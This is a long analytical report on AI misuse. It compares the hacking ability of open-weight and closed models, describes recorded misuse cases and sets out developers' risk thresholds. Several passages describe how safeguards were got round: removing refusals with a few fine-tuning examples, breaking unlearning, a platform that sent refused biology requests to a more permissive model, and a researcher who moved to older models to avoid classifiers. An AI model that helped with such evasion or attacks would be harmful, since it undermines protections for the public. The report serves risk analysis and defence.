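Developers could catch gaps like Anthropic's without delaying a launch by much. They could test every route to a new model, including those for staff, contractors and trusted customers, by sending a few requests that the classifiers should block and checking that the system blocked and recorded them. Such a test on the contractor platforms would probably have revealed the missing classifiers in May 2025.

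## How soon open-weight models reach the same capability

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke into simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5 did. It also reported Anthropic's announcement on 8 December 2026 that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Anthropic can enforce this because it controls access to Claude, but nobody can impose a similar block on Kimi because anyone can download it and run it privately.

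### What a developer gives up with the weights

Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or bans. If the developer finds a weakness, it can publish a fixed version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model persistent and irreversible.

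Training a model on a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove its refusals, and Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Unlearning trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data is more durable, though users can still supply the missing knowledge.

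The size of the largest models partly limits who can run or modify them. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from modifying such models. But one capable team can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified version for others to use.

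A closed model's safeguards therefore protect the public from a capability only until an open-weight model matches it.

### Measuring the lag

AISI measures the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model with about the same score, and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

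The table gives the individual comparisons. The Last Ones is the simulated company network with a 32-step attack.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
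| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.5 months |

AISI's range is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by July. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan a long attack. The difference matters if a person is guiding the model, because a criminal can probably supply a plan more easily than a working exploit.

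Whether an open-weight model appears to have caught up with a closed one can depend on the test. CAISI's evaluation of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also included scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on one set of hacking tasks (49.5% to 46.9%) but much lower on another (42.2% to 66.7%).

The lag between release dates can also shrink either because open-weight developers are catching up or because closed developers are waiting longer before they release. If Anthropic had released Mythos 5 two months later, the lag to Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 2.5 months instead of 4.5, but attackers would still have got Kimi on the same day.

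Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lag frontier models by six months to a year in AI capabilities in general.

### Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in December

CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and found it significantly below the leading American models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most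 serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

These results can be consistent with a lag of only a few months, even though the difference in scores was large. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never finished it, so K3 was about five months behind on that test. The scores differed so much because closed models had improved sharply in April. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. K3 was probably further behind in writing exploits than in moving through a network.

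A second tester, Irregular, was more impressed by K3's progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on Irregular's test of attack scenarios.

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training on text. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three networks with stronger security than earlier ones. The detailed results below come from Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

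| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the attacker starts inside a small network with antivirus software | 3 of 10 attempts; 20 of 23 steps on average | 2 of 10 attempts; 19 of 23 steps on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside, with no password | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts; 21 of 23 steps at best |
| Zero Energy: no planted way in | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

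With so few attempts, a difference of one success doesn't show that Kimi is better. Even 12 failures on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. The networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not cover exploit writing, K3's main weakness in July.

AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, but that freely available models were now far more capable. The lag depends on the dates and models compared. It was nearly five months from the release of Mythos 5 to early November, when Moonshot was due to publish the weights. It was about six and a half months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, two months before Mythos 5, to Kimi's October release, if Mythos Preview could have done equally well on these networks. K3.1 Pro was clearly behind the best closed model at the time, since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, broke into Zero Energy in every completed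 run.

### Refusals, costs and removed training data

K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to take software apart, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. An ordinary criminal would therefore get more help from Kimi than from Fable 5, the public version of Claude with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.

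Open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both always solved. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28, a 45-fold difference. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The lower cost doesn't help an attacker if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

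Each successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failures cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and about $420 on the advanced version, which almost anyone could still afford.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Maier (2026) explains in the newsletter *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed this ability rising during training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and measured how many the model could exploit within three attempts.

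*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers may already have had a better exploit writer than K3.1 Pro. Anyone with enough computing power could also train K3.1 Pro further on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

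### Biology

Much less evidence supports an estimate of the lag in biology. AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied its worst-case risks by training it for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, a closed model less than four months older, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang says the study concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to biological capabilities. On this test the addition can't have been large, because comparable open-weight models were already available.

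The scores suggest a lag of less than four months, but they are so similar that the test may simply have failed to distinguish the models. The study is also 16 months old, and Active Site's laboratory trial with novices did not include the Chinese open-weight models.

It would still be risky to assume that open-weight models are far behind in biology. The upper end of Epoch AI's general estimate is a lag of one year. Even with that lag, open-weight models should by mid-2026 have matched the model for which Anthropic introduced biological classifiers in May 2025, unless their developers filtered out the relevant knowledge.

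### Does holding back closed models achieve anything?

The record since April suggests that restricting a closed model can be useful even if open-weight models catch up within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the weights of a model comparable to its June successor became available in November. For about seven months, most attackers could get this level of hacking ability only by defeating a closed developer's safeguards, while Anthropic's partners used it to repair software.

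Other closed models did shorten defenders' head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI could still block requests to GPT-5.5 and close accounts, while Moonshot has no such control over downloaded copies of Kimi.

Restrictions might also slow the developers of open-weight models, some of whom train new models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that K3 was weak at exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block the answers it needed to learn from. This was a conjecture, and even if it is correct, blocking those answers may not be a long-term barrier. Moonshot attributed K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking to its own training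 data and tasks, so a developer may be able to close much of the gap without a closed model's answers.

Restrictions on closed models therefore protect against misuse for months, not permanently. As long as closed models stay ahead, safeguards on the newest ones will cover capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

### How much warning defenders get

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and early April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. An attacker could then download a model able to break into a network like Zero Energy. These dates are extrapolations from a few models, and AISI warned in July that its results could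 not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce that spring's big jumps.

The release of a closed model gives defenders early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do, but it doesn't necessarily cause the open-weight model that follows. If every closed developer waited three months longer to release its models, Moonshot and DeepSeek could continue at much the same pace. Defenders would then have three months less warning, unless the closed developers gave them early access or told them what the models could do.

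More frequent releases mean that defenders face several deadlines at once, though they don't by themselves shorten the time until an open-weight model catches up. OpenAI's numbered versions come out 56 days apart on average, so two to four appear in the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up. Defenders have only those months to prepare each time a version adds a dangerous ability, but versions that don't add one require no new response.

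### Benefits of open weights, and checks scaled to the frontier

Open weights also have benefits that a closed service can't fully provide. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own computers, so confidential data stays in-house. Users can adapt it to a language or profession that large companies neglect, and no provider can change or retire the version they depend on. Safety researchers can examine a model's internal workings, as one AISI team does. Defenders can run the model on their own systems during an attack without waiting for a company to approve them. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review.

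Tse and colleagues propose to protect these benefits by matching the checks to a model's distance from the best closed models:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model level with the frontier would go through standardised tests and follow shared safety guidance.
- A model well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and users.

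This would spare small developers the cost of testing models that add little marginal risk. But the proposal doesn't define "well below" in months or points, which matters for a model like K3.1 Pro. It matched the closed frontier of June but was well behind GPT-6 Astra by its release in October. Moonshot's principle has the same problem. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute limits of hacking ability, and it places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If closed models keep improving, that rule permits increasingly dangerous open-weight releases.

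Tse and colleagues add fixed limits, or red lines, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer would have to suspend the release of any model that crossed one, even if closed models were far ahead. They also argue that these limits should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

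## Recorded cases of misuse and what they show

Records of real misuse show what some people have done with language models, which models they used, and how much of the work they left to the model, whereas tests and trials estimate what people could do. These records are incomplete, and each type has its own bias.

### Where the records come from

Developers have the most detailed evidence because they can read attackers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. The company sees only misuse of Claude, and usually cannot follow an operation once the results leave its platform. It also benefits from appearing vigilant. OpenAI and Google publish accounts of misuse too, but the three companies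 have no common definition of a case, so nobody can simply add up their figures.

Government cyber agencies hear from victims regardless of which company's model the attacker used. However, victims can rarely tell which model it was, and the agencies seldom publish counts. Many countries also require companies to notify a regulator when they lose personal data. Regulators can count these notifications monthly, but the notifications don't usually show whether the attacker used AI.

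Court records can identify the attacker and quote chatbot conversations that police found on a phone or computer. But they cover only people the police have caught, often long after the crime, and few state hackers appear in court. Incident databases mostly collect news reports, so they tend to grow when journalists become more interested in a subject, whether or not incidents have increased.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

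In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, according to *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* (Kozlowskyj, 2025). These included government agencies, banks, technology companies and chemical manufacturers. The hackers breached only a small number of the targets (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

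*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), describes an attack in which hackers connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. Claude scanned dozens of internet-facing services, used a flaw in a public web server to reach the network behind it, and collected keys and passwords that it used to move from system to system. It then packaged tens of thousands of internal records. The hackers set the strategy and ordered the final download.

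The hackers used 30 known attack techniques, and several attackers whom Anthropic rated as low risk used more. This campaign got the highest possible risk score because the model linked the steps of the attack and chose what to try next without further instructions.

### A year of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model helped and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

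Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. The 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to analyze, so they don't measure the total number of attackers. The scoring gives extra points for using agentic coding tools, so wider use of these tools could by itself have raised the scores. That probably explains little of the change, since people who used the ordinary chat window had similar scores.

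The attackers' requests also changed. Requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, while requests to find user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. This fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, although better detection of work inside networks would produce the same pattern. Most attackers still used Claude for preparation. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between systems in a network they had entered, and those 54 had some of the highest risk scores.

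### The main cases of 2026

By 2026, criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way as the state-linked hackers of 2025. The table shows four of Anthropic's cases.

| Attackers | What the model did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state-linked spies | Set up phishing sites, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, sorted stolen data | Chose targets, adjusted the instructions | Over 20 organisations targeted; more than 300,000 national identity records stolen from one |
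| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Tested leaked passwords and keys, explored networks, copied databases | Set broad goals, demanded ransoms, sold data | Data on about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote exploits, scouted foreign networks | Took part in individual break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted; over a dozen possible new flaws found in a month |
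| One French-speaking activist | Developed an exploit, examined targets, built a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets, published the data | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The main change was in the speed of attacks and the number of people they required. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This conclusion rests on its investigators' judgement, because nobody can compare these attackers with a similar group working without AI, as researchers can in an uplift trial.

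More autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Anthropic describes the methods as familiar, mainly stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software, but some of the cases it reports also involved new flaws. The activist used a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a common program for running websites, to get into at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

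### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

The "marked rise" since September that the NCSC described involved agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out the stages of an attack. Security staff use them to test their own defences. The agency named six, of which ARTEX was getting the most attention. Martin said attackers had reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October.

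ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) traces the spread of ARTEX, which its developers released as open-source software in July. The FBI dates malicious use to August or earlier. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, where people downloaded it, on 8 October. By 24 November, an internet search had found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers. Still, the growth suggests that removing the original had little effect once people had copies.

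The NCSC added that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which exploited no new weaknesses. Its staff wrote that the frameworks gave the typical attacker no new capability, but also that they contributed to an uplift in capability. Both statements can be true if the uplift comes from speed and persistence. A person could already find a forgotten password, but a framework can search everywhere for it cheaply, in minutes, and adjust after each failure. The searching is also noisy, so the attacks are easy to detect for now.

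The FBI's December notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes similar methods. Attackers try common passwords on many accounts, test login pages and link several small configuration mistakes until they control a system. The notice calls AI "super intelligence", a term that Skinner attributes to a presidential order, so the name doesn't mean that the attackers have unusually powerful models. The notice is good evidence that these attacks are happening in several sectors, but it doesn't give the number of incidents and isn't good evidence of how much damage they have done.

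### Japan's breach reports

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published one of the few monthly counts, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026). The daily averages make October, which is incomplete, comparable with the other months.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports known to involve over 100,000 people |
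|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| October, to the 16th | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that Japan had 1,256 reports in the previous financial year. It had two thirds as many in the first 16 days of October.

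Reports jumped suddenly, but attacks did not necessarily rise by as much. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach, so one attack on a contractor with 200 clients could produce 201 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that this type of breach has become more common, and the ShinyHunters case shows how one supplier can expose 200 organisations. The commission also counts a report in the month it arrives, which may be well after the attack. But the figures leave out most of finance and telecommunications, so they miss some attacks.

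*Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the attacks used AI tools. The commission's figures can't confirm this, because the commission sorts reports by the number of people affected, not by the attackers' tools.

### Research with biological dangers

Nobody has publicly linked a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to a language model. The closest evidence is Anthropic's account of five research projects on dangerous viruses and toxins. Anthropic says no private company had published such cases before, so their appearance in 2026 shows a change in disclosure, not necessarily in behaviour.

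In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity. The applicants planned to work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had added a feature that sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The case illustrates the weakest-model argument, since the platform sent the request to another company's model after the first company refused it.

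Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models led the researcher to switch to Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two 2025 models, which gave mostly clerical help, data analysis and basic study design. In this case, the safeguards on newer models worked even though older models remained available, because the older models were less capable.

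Anthropic's classifier blocked little of the work in the other three projects, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. In one, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. In the other two, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims.

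None of the five cases has been shown to be misuse in the sense of deliberate harm. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant to hurt anyone. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Readers have drawn stronger conclusions. David Stiefel, in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, calls the report clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI and is encouraged that Anthropic disrupted every case. The hacking cases are much stronger evidence of attempted misuse than the biological ones, and the disruptions are less encouraging given how quickly the platform operator returned. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes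 Weber, a former Pentagon official who wants such capable tools limited to trusted researchers. Anthropic reached a similar view because a classifier can't determine from a technical question what the person intends to do with the answer.

### Fraud, influence campaigns and violence

A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that claimed to have only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, roughly 94 per person. The company still hired real people for video calls, which the model could not make. The scheme needed no new kind of ability, but it let a few staff keep thousands of conversations going at once.

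The nine influence campaigns Anthropic reported fit the earlier finding that reaching an audience is harder than producing content. A French advertising company used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real people reacted to them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude for scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents, and it reached more people because it had a radio station.

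Records of violence are fewer and come mainly from the police and courts. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Later that year, US prosecutors alleged that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had also consulted an AI chat program. Neither account shows that the attacker could not have found the same information elsewhere. At the state level, Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. The operation already had weapons and staff, and it used the model to help with analysis.

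### Which models attackers used

The attackers in Anthropic's misuse report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable lines, and it was illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities without permission). Anthropic partly credits its safeguards for the lack of other cases, but Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Attackers did want the newest models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

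Many attackers stole API keys, which let them run a model at someone else's expense and in someone else's name. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Others bought access from resellers who used false identities or stolen cards. One such reseller stole customers' Claude passwords and secretly sent their requests to a different model, so even an attacker may not know which model they used.

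In its account of the autumn, the NCSC names cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers, so attackers could have used old or new models, open or closed. Overall, the records show that attackers used whatever was good enough and easy to get. A slightly weaker model that is cheap and rarely refuses can therefore be more useful to them than a very capable one with strict controls.

### Do attacks rise after releases?

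Reports from Japan and the NCSC count against the idea that releasing a strong model immediately causes a large increase in attacks. GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, went on sale in April 2026. Japan's breach reports grew by only about 9% a month from April to August, and the NCSC dates the start of the rise it recorded to September. The effect could be delayed, however, because attackers may need several months to build tools around a model.

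The dates fit open-weight models and free attack software better. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and ARTEX all appeared between mid-June and the end of July. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have caused the jump in Japan, because Moonshot released it a week after the published figures end. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, close to the start of the British rise, but OpenAI had restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

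A rise in misuse soon after a model release is weak evidence that the release caused it. By one count, developers were releasing about eight models a month in 2026. At that rate, a rise that began on a random day would follow the most recent release by about four days on average, whatever its cause.

These records could have several other explanations. One is that more people now use AI, so more criminals do too. If the number of users doubles and the share who are criminals stays the same, developers will find about twice as many cases even if no model has become more dangerous. AI-assisted crime would still have increased, but because of wider access rather than a more capable release.

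Detection has improved as well. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records, and the FBI published ways to recognise it on 13 November. Attacks that companies would once have recorded as ordinary break-ins may now count as AI-assisted. A company that publishes more cases can also appear to have more misuse.

Ordinary growth in crime explains part of Japan's increase but not most of it. Reports rose by about 13% a month from April to September. At that pace, the first 16 days of October would have brought about 176 reports, but the actual number was 4.7 times as high. Automated attacks, breaches at a few large contractors, or both could explain the jump. To separate these causes, the commission would have to count each break-in once and record how the attacker got in.

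Developers hold data that would better test whether releases increase misuse, but they rarely publish it. They could report confirmed misuse each month for each model, along with the number of users and any changes in how they detect misuse. If misuse per user rose after large gains in capability but not after small updates, that would be much stronger evidence than any individual case.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

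A year without a biological attack is weak evidence about the risk of one, since such an attack might happen only once in decades. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, two years would pass without one 81% of the time. If the chance were 1% a year, that would happen 98% of the time. Someone who first thought both rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 45% chance after two years without an attack.

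The record is even shorter for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra had been available for only three months by early December, and anyone using it to plan a biological attack would probably still need time to get materials and do laboratory work. Earlier years without a recorded attack also involved weaker models, so they can't be added together as if the risk had stayed constant.

The absence of an attack is evidence against the most alarming view, that current models let almost anyone build such a weapon quickly. But the absence could be due to good safeguards, a lack of laboratories or a lack of people who want to try.

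### Defenders' gains

Defenders have clearer numbers, at least for finding flaws. Project Glasswing's restricted model had found thousands by April. Richard Horne of the NCSC said that Linux developers repaired more than a thousand in October alone, and according to Martin, large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though the repair totals don't separate flaws found by AI from others.

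British officials also use frontier models on their own systems. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used the models to scan the government's public code for unknown flaws. In June, Witts (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, had said models were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover.

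Security patches can also help attackers, who can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes on machines whose owners haven't installed it. Some criminals using Anthropic's models were rushing to exploit flaws before owners installed the patches.

Defenders also can't hand over as much work to a model as attackers can. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's computer, but a hospital can't accept that from its own security system. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough. The FBI still recommends automating a few urgent steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and having people review them afterwards.

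The biggest recorded gains have come from restricted models helping programmers repair previously unknown software flaws, but most of the autumn attacks used stolen passwords, exposed keys and flaws that already had fixes. A company that installs every Linux update can still lose its data if someone leaves a working password in a public file.

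## Developers' risk ratings and outside forecasts

Before a release, a developer has to turn its test results into a decision about whether the model is safe enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which use capability thresholds. Their process usually has four steps:

1. The developer describes a threat model: who might do harm, how, and what a language model would contribute.
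2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which that harm would become much more likely.
3. It tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer applies stronger safeguards.
4. It judges the residual risk and decides whether to release the model.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower work can follow, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence without a formula and advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice. The group also judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes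 economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not state what probability of such harm would meet this standard.

### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's two thresholds are High and Critical. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and METR's comparison lists only one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

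| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2, as of August 2026: can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise in making novel weapons |
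| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None listed |

The Anthropic entry for CB-1 follows the definition in *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what one person or group could do with a model, while Google DeepMind refers to expected harm. In principle, a model could therefore reach Google DeepMind's level by helping many people a little.

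OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so neither developer can hide growth in capability by comparing each model only with its predecessor.

For hacking, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

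Anthropic has no matching rating. METR listed cyber operations among the threats covered by Anthropic's 2025 policy, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four other categories: sabotage by models, automated research, known weapons and novel weapons. Anthropic tests and restricts its models' hacking ability, but two models with similar hacking skills could still get a top-level warning from one company and no catastrophic-risk rating from the other.

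### Ratings by model

Until May 2025, the leading developers said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how four of them switched to relying on safeguards within about three months. The table lists the judgements made since then. Anthropic rates the risk from all its models together, so each of its ratings appears beside the most capable model it covers.

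| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's judgement | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons (then called CBRN-3) | Not ruled out | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High, biology | Possibly reached | Sufficiently minimised |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind's CBRN level | Possibly reached | – |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI's biological and chemical category | Possibly reached | – |
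| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model for hacking | High, cyber | Treated as reached | Sufficiently minimised |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CB-1 | Stricter protections applied | Very low but not negligible; corrected to low in August |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CB-2 | Not reached | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
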